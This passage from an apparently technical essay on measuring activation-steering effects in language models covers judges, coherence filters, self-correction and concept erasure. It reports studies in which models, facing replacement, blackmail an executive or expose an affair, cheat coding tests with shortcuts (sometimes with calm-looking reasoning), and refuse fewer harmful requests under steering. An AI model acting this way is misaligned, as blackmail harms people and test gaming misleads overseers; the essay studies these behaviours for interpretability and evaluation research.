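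Counts and task outcomes are easier to reproduce, but they depend on good definitions. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company. Counting only blackmail attempts would make that look like an improvement. In the researchers' coding tasks, the model sometimes passed every test with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem, so the pass rate alone would also have been misleading.

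### Do the judges agree?

Raw agreement can look high when one label is rare. Suppose two judges each mark 10 of 100 replies as mournful and agree on 84 replies. They share only 2 of the 10 that each marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

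Agreement between model judges and humans also depends on the property being judged. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a model judge matched the consensus of human annotators on 99% of 100 texts for sentiment and 97% for topic, but on only 89% for formality and 73% for fluency, the property experimenters use to filter out damaged text. The sample covered several steering configurations and every fluency level, which makes it more informative than a sample of ordinary replies. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 between a model judge and a single human on 50 outputs. With only one human, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from errors by the judge.

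A cheaper check is to use a second model as a judge. *ORBIT* (2026) compares judges from two model families and finds correlations of 0.78 for the target traits and 0.86 for coherence. However, correlation doesn't reflect constant differences. If one judge scores every reply 15 points lower than the other, the two correlate perfectly, but a cut-off of 60 will discard different replies depending on the judge. The experimenter should also compare the judges' decisions at the planned cut-off.

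Two language models may also share a weakness, such as reacting to sad words. *Genesis Steering* (2026) therefore checks its refusal judge against a trained classifier and a regular expression, which searches for set phrases. On the two steered models, the judge's agreement with the classifier had kappas of 0.72 and 0.76, and its agreement with the regular expression had kappas of 0.68 and 0.70. The best replies to give to human readers are those on which such different methods disagree.

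### Steering the events in a story

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured content by counting events. They asked four models to "Write a long story", collected 2,000 stories, and had another language model, gpt-6-sol, mark the main events. Each event received one or more of three labels: internal (a character's thoughts or feelings change), social (a relationship or social position changes) or world-state (something changes in the physical world). They then trained probes to predict each event's labels from the activations at the end of the previous event.

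The main steering experiment used OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and the probe for social events. The model generated stories from 100 random seeds under four conditions: no steering, a push along the probe direction, a push against it, and a push of the same size in one fixed random direction orthogonal to it. This was repeated at six strengths, measured in standard deviations of natural activations along the probe direction. The annotator didn't know the condition, strength or seed.

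Steering worked in both directions only at the two highest strengths, 16 and 32 standard deviations. The table shows the average share of a story's events that were social.

| Condition | 16 standard deviations | 32 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| Towards social events | 56.6% (+17.1 points) | 67.1% (+26.1) |
| Away from social events | 15.1% (−24.4) | 8.3% (−32.7) |
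| Random direction | 32.9% (−6.6) | 33.2% (−7.8) |

The random push also lowered the share, so part of the 24.4-point fall may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Compared with this single random push, steering at the lower strength raised the share by 23.7 points in one direction and lowered it by 17.8 points in the other.

At the lower strength, steering towards social events also reduced the share of internal events by 7 percentage points and of world-state events by 10, while steering away from social events raised the share of internal events by 12. An event can have several labels, so a rise in one type doesn't force a fall in another. The steering therefore changed the general make-up of the stories as well as the property the probe was trained to predict.

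The share of social events can also rise because other events disappear. At the lower strength, the average number of social events per story rose from 3.6 to 4.6, while the total fell from 9.1 to 8.2. At the higher strength, the number of social events rose by about a third, but their share rose by nearly two thirds because the total fell to 6.6. Of the 100 stories steered towards social events at that strength, the annotator flagged 8 for disruptive repetition and 5 as degenerate, and found no events in 7. These groups can overlap.

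Jung and colleagues kept every output and scored stories without events as zero, which biases the measured change downward. At the lower strength, 4 stories steered away from social events had no events, which could explain at most about 1.6 points of the 24.4-point fall. Among the 96 seeds that produced events under all four conditions, the fall was still 23.4 points.

The annotator is not fully independent of the probe, because the same model with the same rubric also labeled the probe's training data. If that model mislabels a stylistic habit as a social event, the probe can learn the habit, steering can increase it, and the annotator will count the added instances as social events, so steering will appear to have worked. Three people checked 30 unsteered stories, and their results make this problem less likely. A majority of them accepted 92% of the extracted events, and on events that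 all three accepted, the annotator's social labels agreed with the majority's with a kappa of 0.76. No one did the same check on steered stories, where an unusual style would matter most.

### New words or a new decision

Steering can change either the tone or the content of a reply without changing the other. The dog owner might receive a more cheerful reply that still recommends a grief group, or one that is as gentle as the original but recommends a puppy.

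In refusals, the choice of words and the decision may be closely linked. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found two directions in emotion vectors, one for valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and one for arousal (calm or excited). Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards higher arousal made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and towards lower arousal, more. Their proposed explanation, "lexical mediation", is that words typical of refusal and words typical of compliance lie in different regions of this space, so steering changes how likely the model is to write them. The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77% of refusals and in none of the compliant replies.

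To test this, they selected 21 tokens typical of refusal or compliance. They saved each token's logit at the first position of the reply and held it at that value for the rest.

| Refusal rate | Tokens free | 21 typical tokens frozen | 21 random tokens frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% | 26.0% | 86.5% |
| Steering towards lower arousal | 90.0% | 44.0% | 90.0% |

Freezing the typical tokens greatly reduced refusals, which supports the claim that refusing depends on them. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the steering effect collapses, but their figures don't show this. Steering raised refusals by 3.5 points with the tokens free and by 18 points with them frozen. A rate of 86.5% leaves little room for an increase, and the saved logits may already contain the effect of steering on the first position. In either case, the result doesn't show that steering works only through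 these words, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The random tokens are also a weak control. "I" is a likely first word, and holding its logit at that level throughout a reply could disrupt the text. Freezing random tokens is less likely to do so, because most of them are improbable everywhere. A better control would freeze common opening words that occur equally often in refusals and compliant replies, and a judge would check both sets of replies for coherence.

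Sofroniew and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their coding tasks. According to Anthropic's summary, steering against the "calm" vector increased cheating, and the text contained capitalised outbursts and open celebration. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed, with no visible emotion. An emotion classifier would have found nothing unusual in those replies. With steering off, the probe might also score them the same as unsteered text, so a text swap could show a content effect near zero even though the model cheated.

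Reporting that something happened "in some cases" is weaker evidence than reporting a rate. To get a rate, one blind judge could rate the emotional wording in each run and another could record whether the run contains cheating. The experimenter would then compare steered and unsteered runs by the share of all runs in each group that contain cheating but no emotional wording.

### When damage looks like success

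An independent researcher ran the blackmail scenario on Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed the executive in about 67% of unsteered runs. By the end of the model's reasoning, a probe could predict blackmail with an AUROC of about 0.74. Steering along the probe's direction hardly changed the blackmail rate, but projecting that direction out of all 48 layers reduced it to zero.

All 15 outputs were gibberish, made from the same few junk tokens and running to the length limit. They contained no blackmail because the model could no longer write an email, not because it had decided against blackmail. Projecting out random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts.

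The researcher then steered at one layer along a direction from calm to desperate text, and graded coherence separately:

| Push | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (calm) | 0% | 73% |
| −1 | 13% | 100% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| +1 | 80% | 80% |
| +2 (desperate) | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions of size 2 | 0% | 0% |

Blackmail falls to zero at both ends of the scale, but only the drop at the calm end can count as a change in behaviour. At −1 the effect is large and every output is coherent, although there was no random control of that size. The rise from 67% to 80% is much less certain because it amounts to only two or three runs out of the 15 to 20 in each condition.

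The desperate–calm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the direction that barely changed the rate. The researcher used different layers and scales for the two, so the emotional component may not be why only one of them worked.

Random controls don't always reveal damage. In a pilot by Jung and colleagues, steering Gemma-4-31B by 16 standard deviations lowered its share of social events by 23.7 points, whether they steered towards social events or away from them. All 30 stories in each direction were degenerate and contained no events. Random pushes of the same size produced no degenerate stories. An experimenter who tested only the push away from social events, with a random control, would have seen a large and apparently specific effect.

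Damage can also affect results that look orderly. In the study by Sun and colleagues, steering for arousal at the strongest setting reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. But across their refusal tests, 29 to 71% of arousal-steered outputs at that strength were out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's normal text. At less than half that strength, fewer than 2% were. The smaller changes in refusal at moderate strengths are therefore better evidence about the model's decisions.

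### A scoring protocol

Before generating the test replies, the experimenter should write down:

1. the main outcome, with its rubric, and a few other outcomes that steering shouldn't affect;
2. the judges, their exact prompts, and how many replies from each condition people will check;
3. the steering strengths, chosen on other prompts (Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the prompts they then used for evaluation, and acknowledge that this may flatter the results);
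4. the coherence filter, and the score that a broken or empty reply will receive.

The coherence filter should apply to each reply rather than to the average across replies. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) accepts a setting, meaning a combination of layer and strength, if its mean coherence is above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If 60% of the replies score 4 and 40% score 1, the mean is 2.8, so the setting passes even though 40% of its replies are broken. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* requires the steered model to keep at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence. This adjusts for a strict or lenient judge but can hide broken replies in the same way.

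The definition of coherence matters as much as the threshold. The judge's prompt in *ORBIT* counts responsiveness to the question as part of coherence. A fluent reply that ignores the dead dog and discusses the weather would score badly, so a filter based on that score would discard a real change in content. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tells its judge that a completely incorrect answer can still be coherent, which is closer to the right definition for a filter. The safest filter removes only unreadable or endlessly repetitive text, and the experimenter measures relevance as a separate outcome. The experimenter can set the filter's threshold to reject about 1% of unedited replies, then apply the same threshold to every condition.

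Discarding broken replies can create or hide an effect, because steering influences which replies break. Suppose people judge 70 of 100 unsteered replies to be mournful. With steering, 30 of 100 replies are broken, and 35 of the other 70 are mournful. The rate is then 50% among the coherent replies, or 35% among all replies if none of the broken ones count as mournful. If all 30 broken replies would have been mournful, the rate would be 65%. Steering therefore reduced the rate by 5 to 35 points, and a better judge can't narrow that range, because no one knows what the broken replies would have said.

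The experiment's report should give the number of discarded replies in every condition, the result with and without them, and this range. Klerings and colleagues keep all outputs in the denominator and count only unbroken successes, so a method can't improve its score by breaking difficult cases. This works for claims that steering produced something, such as a past-tense verb. For a claim that a behaviour disappeared, a success has to be a coherent reply without the behaviour. By that standard, the projection that ended blackmail in Gemma succeeded in none of its 15 runs.

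## Recovery in the middle of a steered response

A steered model may go off topic, write that it has made a mistake and then answer the question properly while the steering is still on. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous steering resistance. "Endogenous" means arising inside the model, which suggests that later layers are counteracting the steering. But the model could instead be responding to its own off-topic sentences as it would without steering.

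In McKenzie and colleagues' main example, Llama-3.3-70B explains probability while steering pushes it towards body positions. It first tells the user to stand with both feet together and count the "zaps" in their body. After a passage about sitting, it apologises, writes that these methods aren't real and explains how to calculate probability by counting outcomes. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 for relevance and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which is from optics.

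### Design and rates

The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, tends to be active on one kind of text and has an automatically generated label that describes that text, sometimes inaccurately. To steer with a feature, the team added its direction to the residual stream at every token the model generated.

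The researchers used 38 prompts, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. For each prompt, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's unsteered replies, so that the steering would be unrelated to the question. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because drift towards an abstract topic is hard to recognise.

They calibrated the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the first attempt. Much weaker steering had hardly any effect, and much stronger steering produced repetition or nonsense. Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength.

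A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. It marked a new attempt only where the response included an explicit statement that the steered model was starting again or had made a mistake. A response counted as a recovery if the new attempt scored higher than the first.

Llama-3.3-70B made several attempts in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and recovered in 3.8%. The four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, recovered in less than 1%. In 7,892 trials without steering, no model made more than one attempt. When four other judge models assessed whether responses in a sample contained several attempts, they agreed with the first judge on 90 to 96% of them.

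The difference between models may be due to steering depth rather than size. The team steered Llama-3.3-70B at 41% of its depth and the smaller models at 48 to 62%, so the large model had more layers left to respond to the steering. They chose the 70B model's layer partly because recoveries there were easier to interpret, and they acknowledge that this could bias the comparison.

The recoveries don't seem to depend on sparse autoencoders. With steering vectors computed from random Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses (95% interval 2.0 to 6.5%).

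### Giving the off-topic text to an unsteered model

McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the text alone could trigger a correction:

1. They took steered, off-topic responses from Llama-3.3-70B and kept the first 500, 1,100, 1,500 or 2,000 characters.
2. They gave this opening to the same model without steering, as if it were the start of the model's own reply. This is called prefilling.
3. They let the model continue freely, still without steering, and had the judge count and score the attempts.

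The unsteered model computes every activation from the text, so the edit can affect it only through the words the edit produced. Zhu and Zhu's experiments switched steering off after the opening, but they did not separate the effect of those words from any other effect of the edit.

The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0% of cases after the shortest opening and in 11.3 to 13.5% after the longer ones. In steered runs on the same prompts, without prefilling, the rate was only 2 to 3%. About 95% of the unsteered corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

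The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction. If the model restarted mainly because it detected the steering, restarts should have become rarer once the steering was removed. But the size of the difference between the two conditions is uncertain, because the model wrote its own openings in the steered runs and the selected prompts were those where it had stayed off topic for a long time. A cleaner test would feed the same openings back with steering on and count restarts from the same point.

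Even without steering, the model failed to restart explicitly after most of the openings. Models often overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across fourteen open-source models. A small change in the text can have a large effect on whether a model corrects itself. The same paper cites an 89.3% reduction in the blind spot when the experimenter appends "Wait", and on one set of maths problems in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), this raised accuracy from about 18% to 80%.

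Two further experiments by McKenzie and colleagues fit this explanation. Telling the model to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with several attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which an assistant goes off topic, admits it and returns to the question. They trained it only on the correction and what followed, without steering. The model then restarted more often under steering, and about the same share of restarts improved the answer, so training it to respond to off-topic text was enough to produce more recoveries.

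### Staying on topic after the correction

The text may explain why the model restarts, but the model then has to keep answering the question while steering pushes it away. The first few relevant sentences it writes could keep it on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues compared three conditions, all with steering on, using 447 successful recoveries. A judge scored only the continuation, on a different scale from the earlier scores.

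| Condition | Mean relevance score | Chosen because the steered text improved? |
|---|---|---|
| Steered response with no prefix | 8.7 | No |
| Steered continuation after a clean, on-topic prefix | 30.4 | No |
| Text the model wrote after correcting itself | 54.5 | Yes |

The clean prefix, written by an unsteered model and matched in length to the post-correction text, raised the score by about 22 points over the baseline. The natural post-correction text scored 45.8 points above the baseline, an improvement 2.1 times as large. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that relevant context explains roughly half of the quality after a correction, and they leave the cause of the other half open.

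Selection could explain much of that other half. The 447 recoveries were in the sample because their later attempts had improved, while the continuations after a clean prefix could turn out well or badly. About half of the steered corrections fail. If the failed ones scored 8.7 on this scale, like the baseline, the average over all corrections would be

(54.5 + 8.7) / 2 = 31.6

This is almost the same as the 30.4 for the clean prefix. If the failed corrections scored 30 instead, the average would be 42.3, and about half of the 24-point gap would remain. No one has published scores for the failed corrections on this scale, so the size of the selection effect is unknown.

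Matching the texts' length doesn't remove every difference between them. The natural text follows an off-topic passage and a sentence rejecting it, and the clean prefix has neither. Writing that body positions have nothing to do with probability may work like an instruction to avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues list this stronger context as a possible explanation. They also suggest that self-correction may activate other mechanisms in the model, or that the model may use the steering as information about what to suppress.

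The edit is the same at every generated token, so the prompt, the text so far and the edit together determine all the activations. The model can't carry a separate record of resisting. Internal resistance would have to mean that later layers respond differently to the same edit after a correction than after other relevant text. The scores in the table can't show this because they measure what the model wrote.

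A better experiment would include every correction, whether or not it succeeded. The experimenter would cut each response right after the apology, generate perhaps 20 steered continuations from that point and score all of them. Comparing these with continuations from clean prefixes of the same length would remove the selection for success.

He could then vary the apology by making both it and the off-topic passage about cooking, while the edit still pushes towards body positions. If the model recovers because the apology names the unwanted topic, this apology should work less well than one about body positions. If it works equally well, restarting in general, or some response to the push itself, becomes a more likely explanation.

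### Removing 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model involved in correction. They paired each prompt with its own unsteered response and with responses to other prompts, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the share of responses with several attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a relative fall of 25%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. The average relevance score of first attempts changed little, from 26.3 to 27.4.

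As a control, the team removed three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly as the original ones. With these sets removed, 7.9% of responses contained several attempts and 4.2% contained a recovery, both slightly above the rates with no features removed. So the fall wasn't a general effect of removing active features.

However, the features could contribute simply by representing off-topic text. Any model that corrects itself after reading such text has to represent the mismatch somehow, with or without steering. The experimenter could check this by removing the same features in the unsteered, prefilled model. If corrections fell by a similar proportion there, the features would probably be responding to the text.

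Only 14 of the 26 features were clearly more active on off-topic text. Another 4 were slightly more active on it, but those differences could be chance. The other 8 were on average more active on relevant text. On 20 new prompts, removing the 18 features that were more active on off-topic text lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.3%, and removing the other 8 instead lowered it to 2.9%. With about 240 responses in each condition, these rates correspond to 12, 8 and 7 recoveries, so the differences could easily be chance. The February 2026 preprint described the main ablation as evidence for dedicated consistency-checking circuits, but the revised paper no longer claims to have found a clean monitoring circuit.

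The 26 features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in responses that needed no correction, and their activity began to change before the model wrote its apology. Signs of a correction can also appear early without steering. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used a trained model to translate activations of Qwen3-1.7B into text explanations. Just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", the explanations contained that word in 43.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% before a paragraph that expressed no doubt. An early internal sign of a correction therefore doesn't show that the model has detected steering.

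### Recovery without an announcement

The judge in the main experiment missed any response that returned to the question without an explicit statement that it was doing so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that rated gradual recovery from 0 to 10, and a person blindly rated 40 of the same responses. The person gave an average of 3.3 to the responses that the second judge scored 8 or higher. The second judge had counted as recoveries some responses that never left the topic and others that stayed mildly off topic throughout, so the team didn't base any numerical claims on its scores.

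Counting phrases has similar problems elsewhere. Vitenko counts paragraphs whose first sentence contains an English expression of doubt, but reports one case in which a ban on such words led the model to check its work in Chinese, which this count would miss. For steered responses, a judge could instead rate the relevance of short passages separately, in random order and without knowing where in the response they came from. A recovery would then be a lasting rise in relevance after a clearly off-topic passage, whether or not the model apologised.

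### Reading the steered direction through a recovery

McKenzie and colleagues didn't measure how much of the push survived from layer to layer before and after a correction. The score along the steered direction wouldn't be enough alone, because a passage about standing and sitting probably scores high for body positions even without steering. When the model returns to probability, the score falls because the words have changed.

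The fixed-text measurement of compensation removes that effect because both passes use the same words. The experimenter should apply it to the complete response, with the tokens aligned at the start of the apology, and do the same for failed corrections, responses that never recovered, and clean, on-topic text.

Suppose the edit adds 8 units, and the edited and unedited scores differ by these amounts at a later layer:

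| Text | If wording explains the recovery | If the correction increases compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic passage | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Clean on-topic text | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| Text after the correction | +5.9 | +3.0 |

In the middle column, about the same amount of the push survives on all three texts, so the model has returned to the question without cancelling more of the push. In the last column, later layers remove nearly 3 extra units after the correction, and relevant text alone doesn't have this effect. If only +3.0 also survived on the clean text, on-topic wording in general would explain the extra removal.

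The experimenter should also record the size and direction of the whole difference between the two passes, because the push can turn towards other directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, took this kind of measurement in a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained to report injected concepts. The difference turned towards a shared direction associated with detection, and its cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41. An experimenter who measured only along the original direction could mistake such a turn for cancellation.

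Shih and colleagues add a vector at one layer and subtract the same vector at a later one, keeping the changes it caused in the layers between. In all fourteen of their tests, the subtraction removed the steering effect until late in the network, where much of the effect survived from about blocks 18 to 25. Running this test before and after a correction would show whether the effect of the edit still depends on the original vector.

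Extra cancellation after a correction wouldn't show that the model had detected the edit. Layers may restore disturbed activations without any control, which Finlayson and colleagues compare to the way a dead trout's body can move upstream in turbulent water. Detecting an edit also doesn't necessarily make a model less susceptible to it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards a wrong answer, the detection-trained models gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models. Part of that difference arose because the original models more often produced garbled text under strong steering, which didn't count as the targeted answer.

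## Testing whether the model still has and uses the information

Suppose the push in the dog example lowers the sadness score on a fixed text by 4 units, as intended, and the score is still 4 lower at every later layer. But when the model writes freely, blind judges find the steered replies just as mournful as the unsteered ones, even though no layer has written the signal back along w. Perhaps the model never used the signal along w to set the tone of its replies, or perhaps it also holds the same information in another direction.

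### The same information in two places

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains redundant encoding with a two-coordinate example. Let y be 1 for a sad text and 0 for any other, and suppose the activation contains y twice, h = (y, y). A probe that reads the first coordinate is always right. Projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y), so the probe scores every text as zero. A new probe trained on the edited activations reads y from the second coordinate and is always right.

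A silencing test with one direction can't show whether the model needs the information, because the effect on behaviour depends on which copy the later layers read. If they read the silenced copy, the behaviour changes even though the information is still there. If they read the other copy, the behaviour stays the same, even if it depends entirely on y.

To check for a second copy of the information, the experimenter runs labelled texts through the model with the edit on, saves the activations at the hook layer and above, and trains a new probe at each layer. The experimenter then tests the new probes on texts that weren't used to train them.

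This check is useful only for edits that delete information. Subtracting 4 units moves every activation by the same amount, so a new probe at the hook layer can classify as well as before with a different constant. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows the same for edits that shrink a direction without removing it. The experimenter should instead project the direction out or set every score to the same target.

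Jiang trained small models, including transformers and Mamba (a design that updates a running state instead of using attention), on three tasks. The tasks were to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, how a series of moves had reordered three objects, and how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang projected out one probe direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 models. In the bracket task, the models lost close to a third of their accuracy after the projection, while the new probes lost none.

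Larger language models show similar redundancy. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) removed the directions of probes for categories of harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, and new probes were again highly accurate. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept's direction eliminated 66% of the separation between classes on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The effect is large and specific, but the remaining third of the separation may be enough for a new probe to detect the concept or for the model's later layers to use it.

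A new probe may also succeed by detecting words such as "funeral" instead of a second copy of sadness, so the experimenter should again include test texts whose wording and meaning disagree.

An experimenter who removes a direction should also check how much the activations vary along it. Experimenters often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe, and converting the probe's weights back to the original scale can produce a direction along which the activations hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, the activations varied no more along one of Jiang's probe directions than along a random direction, so the 0.02% drop in accuracy after its removal was not evidence that the model could do without the information.

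### Removing directions repeatedly

If one copy remains, the obvious next step is to remove that one too. In *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), this became a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The experimenter trains a linear probe, projects its direction out, trains another on what remains, and continues until no new probe beats guessing the most common class. For a concept with two classes, the result after k rounds is

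h′ = h − (w₁·h)w₁ − (w₂·h)w₂ − … − (w_k·h)w_k

Each w has length one and is at right angles to the earlier ones, because each probe sees only what the previous projections left.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of a method for removing gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They expected this, since the method removes only what a linear classifier can find.

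In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to test whether a model uses the information. They removed a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and measured how well it still predicted them. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random directions |
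|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

BERT clearly relied on part of speech. It hardly relied on phrase boundaries at that point, although a probe could predict them with 86% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common class. The last row doesn't show whether BERT relied on grammatical relations, because the method had to remove so many directions that removing as many at random did just as much damage.

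Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed property back as a separate input and retrained the output layer. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. Knowing a hidden word's part of speech itself helps predict the word, so this recovery is weak evidence that the method removed only the intended property.

Other studies found that INLP often removes more than the target concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), probes gave weight to other features even when the data made it as easy as possible to learn only the concept's own. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection based on class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection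 or LEACE* (2025) therefore recommends replacing INLP in amnesic probing.

Even so, the comparison with random directions can be decisive. On the odd-ones and reordering tasks, Jiang's models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. When directions were removed repeatedly, the models lost 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 4% when the same number of random directions was removed. In the bracket task, repeated removal took out 100 of the 128 dimensions, and removing random directions was destructive too. The fair comparison there was at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% with the probe directions and 4% with random ones.

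These results don't carry over directly to a large model. In Jiang's pretrained models, which had 130 and 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions. Also, in one small model, no linear probe could read the answer after the removal, but the model solved the task as well as before.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

*LEACE* ("least-squares concept erasure", 2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a formula. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average training loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC depends on how the scores rank.

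Among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the class means equal with the smallest average squared change. For a concept with two classes,

h′ = h − c · [a·(h − μ)] / (a·c), with a = Σ⁻¹c

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance of all the data. The vector c contains each coordinate's covariance with the class label, and it points along the mean difference. The vector a points along the filter, the direction of the best linear probe. LEACE thus measures the concept along the filter and removes it along the mean difference.

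In the earlier example with sadness and formality, the filter was (5, −4) and the mean difference lay along the first coordinate. The formula then gives

new first coordinate = μ₁ + 0.8(h₂ − μ₂)

and leaves the second coordinate alone. For a token 3 units above average on the first coordinate and 2 above on the second, the first coordinate ends up 1.6 above average. That is the value its formality alone would predict. Projecting out the mean difference would instead have deleted the whole first coordinate, including its information about formality. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept by steering is the same operation as LEACE when the activations have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variance in every direction, which these activations don't.

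The formula works only if it is clear what it means for the concept to be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026) applied LEACE only to medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, and left out concepts such as gender and occupation, where removing one value doesn't determine which should replace it. Sadness is closer to a symptom, but the experimenter should check that the activations after erasure resemble those from neutral texts.

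### What survives the erasure

Two classes can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. Suppose the activation for a sad text is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, and the activation for any other text is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove and no linear classifier can separate them. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every sad text and −1 for every other text. An MLP can compute such products and write the result along a single direction, where the next linear probe will detect it.

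Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed this in DINOv2, an image model. They trained it to classify birds while LEACE erased the background (land or water) at layer 9. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again within two layers. The model could adapt to the erasure during training, so a model with fixed weights may not recover as completely.

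Recovery also occurs in models that can't adapt. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and gave the model the full sentence, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a galaxy's apparent size was nearly as readable one attention step after erasure as it had been before. The study had fitted LEACE to the average activation over all tokens, so LEACE's guarantee didn't cover individual tokens. Fitting LEACE to the average over a whole reply causes the same problem.

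*LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies the formula at every layer in turn to make the erasure more thorough. The experimenter should then test the result with several types of nonlinear probe, because some recover more of the erased concept than others. On one dataset in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), where guessing gives 50.1% accuracy, a neural network recovered the concept with 52.9% accuracy, and a simple method that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) notes that probes are limited attacks and can't certify that the information is gone, so it may survive even if every probe fails.

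If a new probe finds sadness in the dog example, the experimenter can remove that direction too and let the model write again. Suppose the replies stay mournful when he removes either direction alone but become neutral when he removes both, and removing pairs of random directions has no effect. Then the model can apparently use either copy of the information. If the replies stay mournful after a thorough erasure, the tone probably comes from something else, such as a tendency to answer any mention of death gently.

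### When the text does change

A changed reply does not by itself show that the model now treats the user differently. If pushing against sadness makes the model recommend a puppy, the edit may simply have made cheerful words more likely, whatever the model represents about the user. The last-layer vector that worked mainly by making the model begin with "To" is an extreme example.

The difference shows in what the model does next. If the edit has changed a value that the model uses, the model should handle the new value in later steps as it would the same value in ordinary text. Shih and colleagues tested this in a task with a known rule for every step.

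Their model reads a series of moves and outputs the state after each one. A state has a visible part that depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit that also depends on their order. One version of the task uses multiplication of quaternions, which extend the real numbers with three units, i, j and k. Move Q multiplies the state on the left by i, and move T multiplies it on the left by j. The hidden bit can be read as the sign. Starting from 1, Q followed by T gives j·i = −k, while T followed by Q gives i·j = +k.

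Suppose the model has written −k. The experimenter leaves that text alone but edits the activation at the token for the sign, so that it resembles the activation for +k. The rule then predicts the next state:

| Next move | From the written state, −k | From the edited state, +k |
|---|---|---|
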